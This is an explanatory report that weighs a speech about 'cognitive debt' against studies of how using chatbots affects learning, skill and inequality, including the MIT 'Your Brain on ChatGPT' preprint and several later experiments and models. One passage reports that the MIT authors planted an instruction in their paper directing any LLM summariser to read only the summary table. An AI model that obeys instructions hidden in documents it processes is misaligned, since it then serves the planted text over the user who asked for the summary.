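The best-known figure in the critique by Stanković and colleagues is that a study of this design needs about 159 participants. That number assumes a medium-sized effect and a 95% chance of detecting it, which is a demanding target. With the more usual target of 80%, the same calculation gives roughly 100 people, still almost twice as many as took part in the MIT study. Small studies miss real effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they detect, because only estimates that happen to be large reach statistical significance. Some of the MIT paper's charts for single essay topics rest on two to four essays per group.

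The critics also list reporting errors in the paper. One chart includes people who switched from no tools to a search engine, although no such group existed. The discussion section reports higher satisfaction in the no-tools group, but that group was the least satisfied after the first session. Fifteen of its 18 members were happy with their essays, compared with 17 ChatGPT users and all 18 search users.

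The paper contains other mistakes that the critique doesn't mention. It reports 29 theta connections in the ChatGPT group's favour, then a paragraph later reports that there were none. Its breakdown of participants by degree adds up to 55 people instead of 54. None of these mistakes would invalidate the study on its own, but together they suggest that nobody checked the 206 pages very carefully before they went online.

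The critics call the dataset valuable, and they don't claim that ChatGPT is harmless. They think the results probably reflect where people directed their attention during the task rather than any difference in their ability to learn.

### What does "cognitive debt" mean?

The debt metaphor comes from software. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) recounts that in 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to borrowing money, because it saves time now but slows the work down later. *PAUSE* (2026) credits Kosmyna and colleagues with coining the term "cognitive debt," which applies the metaphor to the mind. They define it as a condition in which repeated reliance on systems such as LLMs replaces the mental effort that independent thinking requires. They expect the later effects to include less critical inquiry, less creativity and more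 vulnerability to manipulation.

The study didn't measure any of those long-term effects. The paper introduces the definition while discussing a different, preliminary observation that former ChatGPT users seemed to return to a narrow set of ideas and phrases in the fourth session. One example is the phrase "before speaking", from essays on whether we should think before we speak. Most people would find that phrase hard to avoid, with or without ChatGPT.

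There is even less evidence for "accumulation", the other important word in the paper's title. A debt that accumulates should get worse over time, but among the ChatGPT users, failures to quote fell from 18 to six over three sessions, and the number claiming full ownership of their essays rose from nine to 12. Their connectivity did fall, but the authors attributed this to efficiency.

Later writers have used "cognitive debt" in other ways. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) raises the possibility of a cycle in which students who delegate mental work become less able to do it, and so delegate more. This seems closest to what Chieng meant. Software researchers also use the term for a team's fading understanding of its own program. In the economic model of *Cognitive Debt* (2026), it is the gap between what a person's tasks demand and what the person could do unaided. By that definition,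 someone who uses AI to take on harder work can build up a large debt without losing any ability. People who agree that AI causes cognitive debt may therefore still disagree about whether it weakens minds.

### What the authors asked people not to say

Journalists wrote about the paper within days of its release on 10 June 2025, and its authors soon objected to much of the coverage. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answer "No!" to the first question, whether it is safe to say that LLMs are making us dumber, and ask readers to avoid words such as "stupid", "dumb", "brain rot", "harm" and "damage". Kosmyna told Scientific American that the study had found "no stupidity, no brain on vacation", and that it couldn't address whether habitual use changes how people think in the long term.

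The researchers deserve credit for this, though their own paper had encouraged some of the alarm. Its summary refers to "a likely decrease in learning skills", and one of its headings is "Cognitive 'Deficiency'". The summary on the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, is softer. It describes the study as preliminary and its aim as exploring "potential changes in learning skills".

The authors also complained that many people had used LLMs to summarise the paper. They had prepared for this by planting an instruction that told any LLM to read only the summary table. Kosmyna told TIME that AI summaries had invented the detail that participants used GPT-4o, which she believed the paper never specified. *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* points out that the paper does specify it.

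### Has anything appeared since?

There is no sign of a peer-reviewed version after eighteen months. MIT's publication page still listed Kosmyna and colleagues' paper only as a preprint in August 2026, and *PAUSE* described it as one in September. Kosmyna and Hauptmann said in 2025 that review had begun and could take four months to two years, so the delay isn't evidence that a journal has rejected it.

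They also promised a second study, on "vibe coding" (having an LLM write software from instructions in ordinary language), and had already collected the data for it. By November 2026, the updates that the MIT Media Lab listed for Kosmyna were mostly press coverage and included neither the programming study nor a reply to Stanković and colleagues, though either may still appear.

### How the speech compares with the study

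Chieng named a real study and borrowed a phrase from its title, so he quoted it more carefully than many people who shared it online. In the published quotations, he doesn't attribute the word "dumber" to MIT. But he went from the study to mediocre people getting dumber within a few sentences, and a listener could easily have assumed that the study had proved the claim.

Chieng blamed the debt on *excessive* use of LLMs. Most participants in the study spent an hour writing essays, and the researchers didn't compare heavy users with light ones, so the study can't show how much use is excessive. It also can't show a lasting decline, because the researchers never tested anyone's general ability to reason or write before and after. Later experiments that tested how well people perform without AI after using it are much better evidence for or against his warning.

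The study doesn't support his claim about mediocre people, because the researchers didn't sort participants by ability, and the participants all came from selective universities. If anything, it counts against his "good news" for the graduates, because the people who couldn't quote their own essays were from those same few Boston-area universities, and ten of the 54 participants were from Harvard.

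"Your Brain on ChatGPT" comes closest to Chieng's view when it suggests keeping AI away from learners until they have put in enough effort of their own. Kosmyna told Scientific American that "the timing might be important". Chieng made much the same point when he spoke of needing to kindle the fire before adding the fuel. This may well be good advice, but the study's evidence for it comes from nine people who wrote three essays by themselves and then one with ChatGPT.

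## Do people think less well on their own after using AI?

People who get answers from a chatbot tend to do worse when they then work alone, at least in the minutes that follow. People who ask it for explanations usually do no worse than people without AI, and sometimes do better. No experiment so far has shown a chatbot making anyone permanently lose a skill they already had.

Chieng's warning about cognitive debt could mean any of three things. The mildest is that people put less effort into a task while AI is helping them, which is most of what the MIT study measured. A more serious one is that they then do badly on similar tasks without AI, and the most serious is that they lose the ability permanently. Less effort doesn't necessarily lead to either of these. Splitting a restaurant bill with a calculator, for example, takes less effort and does no harm.

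Most of the later experiments measure how well people do without AI soon after using it. They usually test material that was new to the participants, so a low score means that someone failed to learn it. That matters a great deal to a student, but it doesn't show that the person's ability to think has declined.

### Ten minutes of help, then none

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had a GPT-5 assistant beside the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the assistant every solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After that, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone tried the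 same three problems alone.

Participants could skip any problem and earned the same amount no matter how many they got right, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving up. They repeated the experiment with 667 people, then ran a version in which 201 people answered reading questions from SAT practice material. Each session took about 15 minutes. The table shows how people did on the final three problems.

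| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, no-AI group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no-AI group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. These rules removed 43 of the 163 people working without AI but only six of the 191 with it, because weak participants in the AI group could copy answers to reach the threshold. The AI group therefore kept more of its weakest members. Liu and colleagues noticed this and fixed it in the repeat by testing everyone on easy fractions before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six.

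The fairest estimate for fractions is a drop of six points, which still matters after so little exposure to AI. The evidence that people give up more easily is weaker, because the difference in how often people skipped problems in the repeat experiment, the largest of the three, could easily be chance.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the study, they also asked people how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mostly got answers from it later solved 65% of the problems on their own and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI.

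People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the results don't show that hints are harmless and answers aren't. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used it at all, and they solved 89%. That was 12 points more than the no-AI group, who had also worked alone. They were probably better at fractions or keener to begin with, even though the short test at the start found no significant difference. Some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers may have the same cause.

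The experiments also can't show why people did worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes ordinary effort feel harder. Another possible explanation is that the no-AI group had just practised fractions and the AI group mostly hadn't. Or people paid a flat fee may have stopped trying once they lost access to the AI. Only the first explanation would be a change in how people approach thinking in general, and the researchers caution against assuming that AI lowers persistence in every kind of task.

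### Word problems and graph problems

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in ordinary schoolwork. They analysed 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 of students, from about age ten up to college, using ALEKS, an online program that teaches mathematics.

The researchers couldn't see who was using AI, so they compared the time students spent on word problems and graph problems in ALEKS. A student can paste a word problem into ChatGPT and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems are much harder to give to a chatbot, because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it around. If students had become lazier, or ALEKS had changed, they should have spent less time on both kinds. If they were giving their work to chatbots, the time should have fallen mainly on word problems, and only after ChatGPT came out in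 November 2022.

Their model puts this comparison into an equation:

Y(j,q) = δ(j) + τ(q) + β × S(j) × T(q) + u(j,q)

Y is the average logarithm of the time students spent on topic j in quarter q. The term δ accounts for some topics always taking longer than others, and τ for anything that affected every topic in the same quarter, such as exam season. S is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems. T is 0 before ChatGPT's release and the number of quarters since then afterward. The term β measures how much faster time spent fell on word problems than on graph problems, and u is the variation the model doesn't explain.

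For college students, β was −0.0284, a relative fall of 2.8% a quarter, which compounds to about 27% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among the youngest. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, since older students do more of their work unsupervised. Time spent on graph problems stayed steady.

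Students might have been learning just as much in less time, so Rismanchian and colleagues looked at a mathematics placement test used by more than 400 American colleges. Most of its questions depend on the student's earlier answers, but about one in 30 is chosen at random, and the researchers used only those. On supervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. That would lower a student's chance of a right answer from 60% to about 53%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. A worse curriculum or weaker students would have lowered scores on both kinds of test, so it's hard to explain both results without AI.

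Comparing questions within the same test is also much more reliable than comparing homework with exams. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored far higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

The evidence that study time fell is convincing, but the fall in learning is less certain. It rests on 6,698 answers, and the drop in the odds of a correct answer could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The test data start in mid-2020, so most of the period before ChatGPT falls within the pandemic. The researchers also measured study time and placement test results in different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who copied homework were the ones who answered wrongly.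 Four of the authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS and competes with chatbots for students' time.

### Learning to code, and understanding the code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied something closer to what graduates do at work. They gave 52 programmers, most of them junior, 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Participants knew the quiz was coming but also had instructions to work as fast as possible.

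The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. That gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower, not 17% lower as Anthropic, the maker of Claude and Tamkin's employer, describes it. The gap was widest on debugging (finding and fixing errors). Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from fixing them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance, so on average they learned less and saved hardly any time. Anthropic had little commercial reason to exaggerate this result.

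Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four people who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to fix or check their code, averaged 24% and were also the slowest. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, close to the average for the group without AI. Two people who had the AI write code and then questioned it until they understood had the highest average, 86%. Two people are far too few to base advice on, and they may simply have been good programmers, but the pattern across the groups resembles the one Liu and colleagues found with fractions.

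*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* tested whether people understand code they have just produced with an LLM. Each of 35 students, academics and developers did one short coding task by hand and another with an LLM, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces of code, and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked participants to find them. They had kept this part secret so that nobody would study the code unusually closely.

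People found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written by hand, 80% in code they had produced with the LLM, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They took about 33 seconds per error in their own code, 42 in the LLM code, and 87 in the unseen code. So they understood the LLM code less well than their own, but much better than the unseen code.

The LLM saved people time overall. It cut average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, and people then spent only about 30 seconds longer searching the resulting code for errors. But they also missed more errors, which could matter far more in real software, and each task involved only a single small function. The experiment tested how well people knew one piece of code, not their general skill, so it doesn't show that anyone became a worse programmer.

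### When AI helps people learn

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that ordinary ChatGPT helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. They randomly gave some students access to AI, and about two thirds of those students used it. Everyone then took a test without AI. The control group got 56% of the questions right, and the AI group scored seven points higher. A week later, the AI group was still four points ahead and wrote somewhat better essays without help.

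The results a week later just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the lasting benefit is likely but not certain. Some students broke the rules on the first test, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain nearly in half. Nobody broke the rules the following week. Even allowing for these problems, there is no sign that AI access harmed these students on average.

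The Middlebury students may have done better than the people in Liu and colleagues' experiments partly because correct answers earned them tickets in a cash lottery, which gave them a reason to learn, but time probably matters more. Both groups at Middlebury worked for almost the whole 35 minutes, and the AI group spent more of that time reading and searching and less of it writing. At home, a student can stop as soon as the chatbot has finished the assignment, and the ALEKS data suggest that many do. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge this and don't claim that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

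They also combined 14 earlier randomised experiments that let some students learn with AI and then tested everyone without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores vary), enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 58th percentile. The studies varied widely, from unrestricted ChatGPT use to teacher-guided lessons in Nigeria, and four of the 14 trained medical or dental students. The average leaves out the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin, which would have lowered it.

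*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which reports one of those 14 experiments, compared two versions of the same chatbot. About a thousand Turkish high school students practised mathematics with plain GPT-4, with a version that gave teacher-prepared hints and withheld answers, or with no AI. According to Rismanchian and colleagues' summary, students with plain GPT-4 did 48% better than the no-AI group during practice, but 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. Contractor and Reyes report that students with the hint-giving version scored almost exactly the same on the exam as the no-AI group.

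At Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a purpose-built AI tutor with an active-learning class in a college physics course, and students learned more from the tutor in less time. This is good evidence that AI can teach, but the study didn't compare the tutor with studying alone without AI. It also can't show what happens when students have an ordinary chatbot that will do their homework if they ask. And working through a physics lesson with a tutor isn't an obvious example of the excessive use Chieng had in mind.

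In meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, the measured effect of learning with AI depends heavily on the test. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of people learning to program. Students who had learned with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't when AI was allowed in the exam, but 0.06 lower, almost no difference, when it wasn't. The second result is mostly inconclusive rather than evidence of no effect, because the ten studies had only 1,069 participants in total, six didn't use full random assignment, and the range of plausible values for unaided exams includes both moderate harm and moderate benefit.

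The evidence looks better in mathematics. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis, estimates that AI improves mathematics learning by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, after adjusting for a possible bias in journals towards positive results. The plausible range is zero to 0.72, and the estimate fell slightly in the latest update. Given Maier and colleagues' result, this average is reassuring only to the extent that students took the underlying tests without AI.

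### Which uses do harm?

Much of the evidence that people learn less when AI gives them answers than when it gives them explanations comes from people who chose how to use it. Careful people may both choose better and learn more. Contractor and Reyes address this by collecting six experiments in which everyone had the same AI tool and researchers randomly steered some people towards doing more of the work themselves. In four of the six, those people did better on later tests.

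The largest effect came from an experiment in which 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. Students who used AI with a structured set of prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only the lecture slides, while students who used AI as they liked scored 0.09 higher. But telling people to use AI wisely may not be enough. In one of the two exceptions, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but did not raise their exam scores.

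There is less support for the idea that people should always struggle alone first, which Kosmyna and Chieng both suggested in different ways. Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested a short version of it with 334 university students in Berlin studying economics from a textbook. Students who had an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the book. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor scored 0.13 higher than the book-only group, which could be chance. Waiting didn't help in this study, but reading a textbook for ten minutes is very different from learning a craft.

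Finishing homework quickly may be a better warning sign than using AI. Contractor and Reyes report that Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found lower exam scores among Chinese secondary students who used AI, but mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as everyone else scored the same as students without AI.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of elite programmers, also suggests that heavy AI use isn't always harmful. Yao searched competitive programmers' practice records for signs of AI help, such as more solutions that worked at the first attempt. Among recent entrants who reached the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, those whose practice had shifted most towards these signs tended to perform better when working without AI. Yao attributes this to the qualifying process, which weeds out people who let AI replace their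 practice and keeps those who use it to practise better. The result therefore can't be extended to ordinary users, but it shows that people with similar traces of AI use can differ greatly in what they have learned.

Using AI is harmful, then, when it does the part of a task that would have taught you something and you stop once it has finished. The same use does no harm if you have nothing left to learn from the task or don't need to learn it. This evidence fits Chieng's advice to learn the craft before handing it over fairly well. It fits his warning about *excessive* use less well, because the studies provide more evidence about what people ask AI to do than about how many hours they spend with it.

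### How long do the effects last?

Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin tested people immediately after they had used AI, so their results can't show whether the harm lasted until the next day. Contractor and Reyes found a benefit that probably lasted a week. The longest-lasting harm found in a randomised experiment is in Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025). According to the summary in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, undergraduates who had unrestricted ChatGPT access while learning did substantially worse on assessments weeks later. That result shows worse retention of new material rather than a general decline in thinking.

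Longer use doesn't have to make things worse. In a trial covering 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, teachers used a guided-learning version of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Contractor and Reyes report that students whose teachers did this then scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than other students on a test without AI. The ALEKS data cover a much longer period, but they compare successive groups of students instead of following the same students over time. They suggest that students now know less about word problems when they take the placement test, but they can't show whether those students catch up later.

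Chieng's fear seemed closer to lasting changes in how people think, but the evidence for such changes is correlational. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* reports a survey of 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely said that they reflected less, cared less about understanding and thought less critically in their coursework. This was more common among students who were more confident with computers and more willing to take risks, and experience with AI didn't protect against it. Students who dislike hard thinking may simply be more likely to use AI, although the paper refers to the "effects" of AI use. The students were also judging their own habits.

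Even less is known about whether people lose skills they have already mastered. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who reported a risk of deskilling among doctors performing colonoscopies after AI became part of their work. The AI in that study helps doctors spot growths on a screen and isn't a chatbot. The study also lacked random assignment, so something else may have changed at the same time. To find out whether chatbots weaken the skills of writers or programmers, researchers would have to test experienced people without AI, randomly give some of them access for months, then retest everyone without it.

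## Does AI help able people and make others worse?

Weaker workers usually gain the most from AI when it suggests answers to a well-defined task. Stronger people sometimes gain more when users have to decide for themselves which advice to follow, and in a trial in Kenya AI advice left weaker businesses worse off. There is very little evidence on whether weaker people lose more ability from using AI than stronger people do. The main experiments didn't sort people by intelligence, so they can't show how much intelligence someone needs to benefit from AI.

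### Two separate claims

Chieng's phrase "minimum escape velocity of intelligence" implies that more capable people gain more from AI, and that people below some level of ability gain nothing. His phrase "making mediocre people dumber" implies that less capable people become worse at doing things without AI, and that they lose more ability than others do.

Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose Ana and Ben write reports for a living, and someone scores their work out of 100. The scores in this example are invented.

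| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI, at the start | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| With AI | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Without AI, a year later | 79 | 40 | 39 |

AI nearly closes the gap between their reports, but the gap between their skills grows from 30 points to 39. Chieng would be right that AI had made Ben, the mediocre writer, worse, but wrong about who gained the advantage, since Ben's reports improved by 30 points and Ana's by eight. An employer who saw only the finished reports would not know that Ben was losing skill.

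### Where weaker workers gain most

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster, and the quality of their work improved. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The researchers' 2023 working paper reported a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled agents, with minimal effect on experienced ones.

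This is close to the opposite of an escape velocity. The researchers suggest that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else, which would explain why the best agents had little to gain. They also found evidence that the assistant helped agents learn, so there is no sign that novices lost skill as they got faster.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found that AI had a drawback for the best customer-service agents because it disrupted the way they worked. AI improved how agents talked with customers but not how well they resolved the customers' problems.

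People who do the same job for the same employer tend to be fairly alike, because the employer chose them. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider range of people, using 1,174 recruits from Argentina aged 25 to 45. The lower-education group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree. Everyone read an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly gave some of them an assistant running on GPT-4.1.

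The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations in the lower-education group and 0.83 in the higher-education group. The gap between the groups shrank by about three quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14. In the chat logs, the more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant somewhat better, which may be one reason the gap didn't close completely.

Cruces and colleagues also tested whether people had learned anything. Right after sending their reply, participants had to explain the root cause of the problem and answer questions about the material, all without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had worked alone, and more educated people scored about the same either way. This is only weak evidence against Chieng's claim about mediocre people, because the test covered one problem,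 which everyone had just worked on.

Most of the earlier studies that Cruces and colleagues review also found that AI helped less skilled people more. In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, AI improved performance by about 43% among the weaker half and 17% among the stronger half. In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, and by more among less experienced developers.

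### Where stronger people gain more

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) found a very different result. The researchers randomly gave half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and the other half standard business guides, which people rarely use. Owners could ask the assistant about anything, from raising chickens to coping with bankruptcy, and it usually replied with three to five suggestions. The researchers then tracked both groups' revenue and profit for two months.

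On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made businesses that had been performing poorly do nearly 10% worse, and may have made those that had been performing well do over 15% better. The evidence for the harm is stronger. By the working paper's estimates, chance alone would produce a loss that large less than 1% of the time, and a gain that large about 7% of the time.

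Strong and weak businesses differed in which of the AI's roughly two dozen suggestions they acted on. Weak businesses tended to cut prices and spend more on advertising, generic advice that can easily lose money. Strong ones found ideas that suited them, such as a backup source of power for blackouts or gaming accessories to rent out in a cybercafé. The strong businesses didn't use AI more or ask it better questions, and the advice they received was similar. When a computer model was trained on the owners' messages to separate strong businesses from weak ones, its predictions were no better than guesswork. This explanation is less secure than the difference in results because it comes from an exploratory analysis of what owners wrote.

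The Kenyan trial is the best evidence for Chieng's idea that people need some ability of their own before AI can help them. But it measured the owners' income while they had the assistant, so it doesn't show that anyone became dumber. Low profits are also a poor guide to an owner's intelligence, since a bad location or a lack of money can hurt a business. The typical owner in the trial was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for only a year.

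Cruces and colleagues list other cases where stronger people gained more. In a university debating competition, AI helped the stronger debaters most. In data on more than 160,000 software developers, productivity gains went mostly to experienced programmers, and beginners benefited little. That conflicts with the field experiments on developers, so occupation alone doesn't predict who will gain.

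### Why do the results differ?

The most likely explanation is that the two tasks require different amounts of judgment from the user. A support agent gets a suggested reply to a specific customer, and it is often close to what the best agents would say, so a novice can do well just by accepting it. A Kenyan shopkeeper gets a list of ideas that all sound sensible and has to work out which fit the shop. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* quotes the researchers as concluding that user judgment is critical when advice is "open-ended rather than constrained".

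The Boston Consulting Group experiment supports this. On a task too hard for the AI, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. So the same kind of tool that helped consultants on other tasks made similar consultants do worse when they needed to reject its answers.

Judgment may not be the whole explanation, because the Kenyan trial differed from the others in many ways. GPT-4 probably had less information about Kenyan shops than about American office work, and a struggling business has less money to cover the losses from a mistake. A cleaner test would give everyone the same problem, randomly assign them either a single recommendation or a long list, and compare how weak and strong performers did with each.

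The participants in Argentina and Kenya also used chatbots, and it isn't clear whether AI agents that carry out whole tasks on their own favour weaker or stronger users. Agents leave a weak user fewer steps to get wrong, but someone still has to choose the task and notice a bad result. The pattern could also change more than once as AI improves. Cruces and colleagues cite a model by Benzell and Myers (2026) in which inequality can rise at one stage of AI progress and fall at another.

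### What the model of cognitive debt implies

Economists have used formal models to try to work out AI's long-term effects on skill. These models show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true.

In *Cognitive Debt*, Shuchen Meng of New York University gives each person two quantities. Cognitive capital, k, is the ability to reason and check things without AI. Cognitive debt, b, is the gap between k and what the person's tasks demand. In each period, people choose a, the share of the demanding steps they hand to AI, and x, the amount of deliberate practice they do. While AI works well, a person's output is:

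y = k × G(a, q)

Here q is the quality of the AI. G equals 1 for someone who hands nothing over, and it rises as they hand over more, though by less each time. AI therefore multiplies a person's existing ability. If G is 1.5, someone with a k of 10 produces 15 instead of 10, and someone with a k of 4 produces 6 instead of 4.

Sometimes AI fails, or a task turns out to be beyond it. Output is then:

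y = k × G(a, q × s) − κ × z × b

The fraction s lowers the AI's effective quality, z is the severity of the failure, and κ sets how much each unit of debt reduces performance. Two people who normally look equally productive can therefore perform very differently during a failure if one has more debt.

Two more equations describe how capital and debt change from one period to the next:

k(next) = (1 − δ) × k + ℓ(1 − a) + ν × x

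b(next) = (1 + r) × b + d(a) − ρ × x

Skill, or cognitive capital, fades at the rate δ. People rebuild it by doing work themselves, which adds ℓ(1 − a), and by practising, which adds ν per unit of practice. Existing debt grows at the rate r. Handing work to AI adds d(a) to it, and each unit of practice removes ρ. Meng's simulation sets δ at 4% and r at 10%, so someone who hands everything over and never practises loses 4% of their skill each period, while their existing debt grows by 10% before they add any more.

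The assumption that people learn less when they hand more of their work to AI is reasonable, but the size of the effect is unknown. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who could get AI help cheaply improved by 1.32 correct items a minute, compared with 1.95 for people without AI. That difference could be due to chance.

In Meng's model, able people lose the most skill, contrary to what Chieng claimed. Because AI multiplies ability, they get more out of each step they hand over to it, so they hand over more. They then do less of their own thinking, and their lead in cognitive capital shrinks. Meng also argues that, under an extra condition, they end up with less cognitive capital than people who started behind them. This looks doubtful even within the model, because the two groups differ only in their starting ability.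 As the gap closes, able people lose their reason to use AI more heavily, so the two groups should end up about level.

Meng acknowledges that the result depends on AI helping able people more. If it helps less skilled people more, as in the customer-support study, they hand over more work to it and lose skill faster, as Ben does in the example above. In either version, the people who gain the most from using AI lose the most skill. Chieng said able people would gain the most and mediocre people would lose the most, but the model doesn't produce that combination.

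Meng's model doesn't produce an escape velocity either. Anyone with some cognitive capital can raise their output with AI while the AI works. The model's thresholds are for the ratio of debt to capital. In the simulation, Meng marks the danger zones at 0.5 and 1.2, and even a brilliant person can enter them by borrowing heavily.

### A model with a threshold

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) presents a model much closer to Chieng's idea. In the model, AI sometimes fails, and skilled people are better at noticing when it does. Everyone checks the AI's output and then decides how much effort to put in, and effort builds skill.

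In a version of the paper's simplest example, a finished task is worth 1, and AI is equally likely to finish it or contribute nothing. A worker's skill completes part of the task without effort. Effort can complete the rest, but each unit of effort subtracts 0.7 from the worker's payoff. The weaker worker can't tell whether the AI has failed, while the stronger worker always can.

| | Weaker worker | Stronger worker |
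| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Effort without AI | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Output without AI | 1 | 1 |
| Average effort with AI | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average output with AI | 0.6 | 1 |

Without AI, both workers finish the task, and the weaker one gets more practice, which helps that worker catch up. With AI, effort makes a difference only half the time. The weaker worker can't tell when, so each unit of effort returns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.7 burden of making it. That worker therefore stops trying, which lowers their average output from 1 to 0.6 and removes the practice that would have closed the gap. The stronger worker steps in only when the AI has failed, so their output stays at 1.

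Most people can spot some failures but not all. In the model, effort subtracts 0.7 from a worker's payoff and adds 1 only if the AI has failed, so workers step in only when they are at least 70% sure it has. If AI fails half the time, their checks have to be right at least 70% of the time. Workers whose checks are less accurate accept whatever the AI produces, even when something looks wrong. Aouad and colleagues show that a population can then split into low-skill and high-skill groups, because workers above this accuracy threshold keep practising and many of those below it don't.

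More reliable AI can raise the threshold. If the AI works 80% of the time, the same calculation requires checks that are right about 90% of the time, because more of the apparent failures are false alarms. People below the threshold also lose less, since the AI fails less often.

This is the best formal case for Chieng's claim, but the split appears only for some combinations of costs, AI reliability and speed of forgetting. In the example, both workers practise less than they would without AI, so any improvement in the stronger one isn't due to AI. The threshold is a level of skill at checking a particular kind of work. People can learn that skill, and someone could be above the threshold in accounting but below it in law.

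The tipping point is different in other models. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models people's capability and their habit of delegating as affecting each other, with a critical threshold past which the loss of skill becomes self-reinforcing and irreversible. It proposes randomised trials to measure two of the quantities its predictions depend on.

### Intelligence, expertise and effort

Chieng spoke of intelligence, but the researchers mostly sorted people by other characteristics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used experience and skill at the job, Cruces and colleagues education, and Otis and colleagues business performance. These may be related to intelligence, but they don't measure it. A brilliant graduate in the first week at a support desk is a novice, and would probably find the assistant as useful as other novices do.

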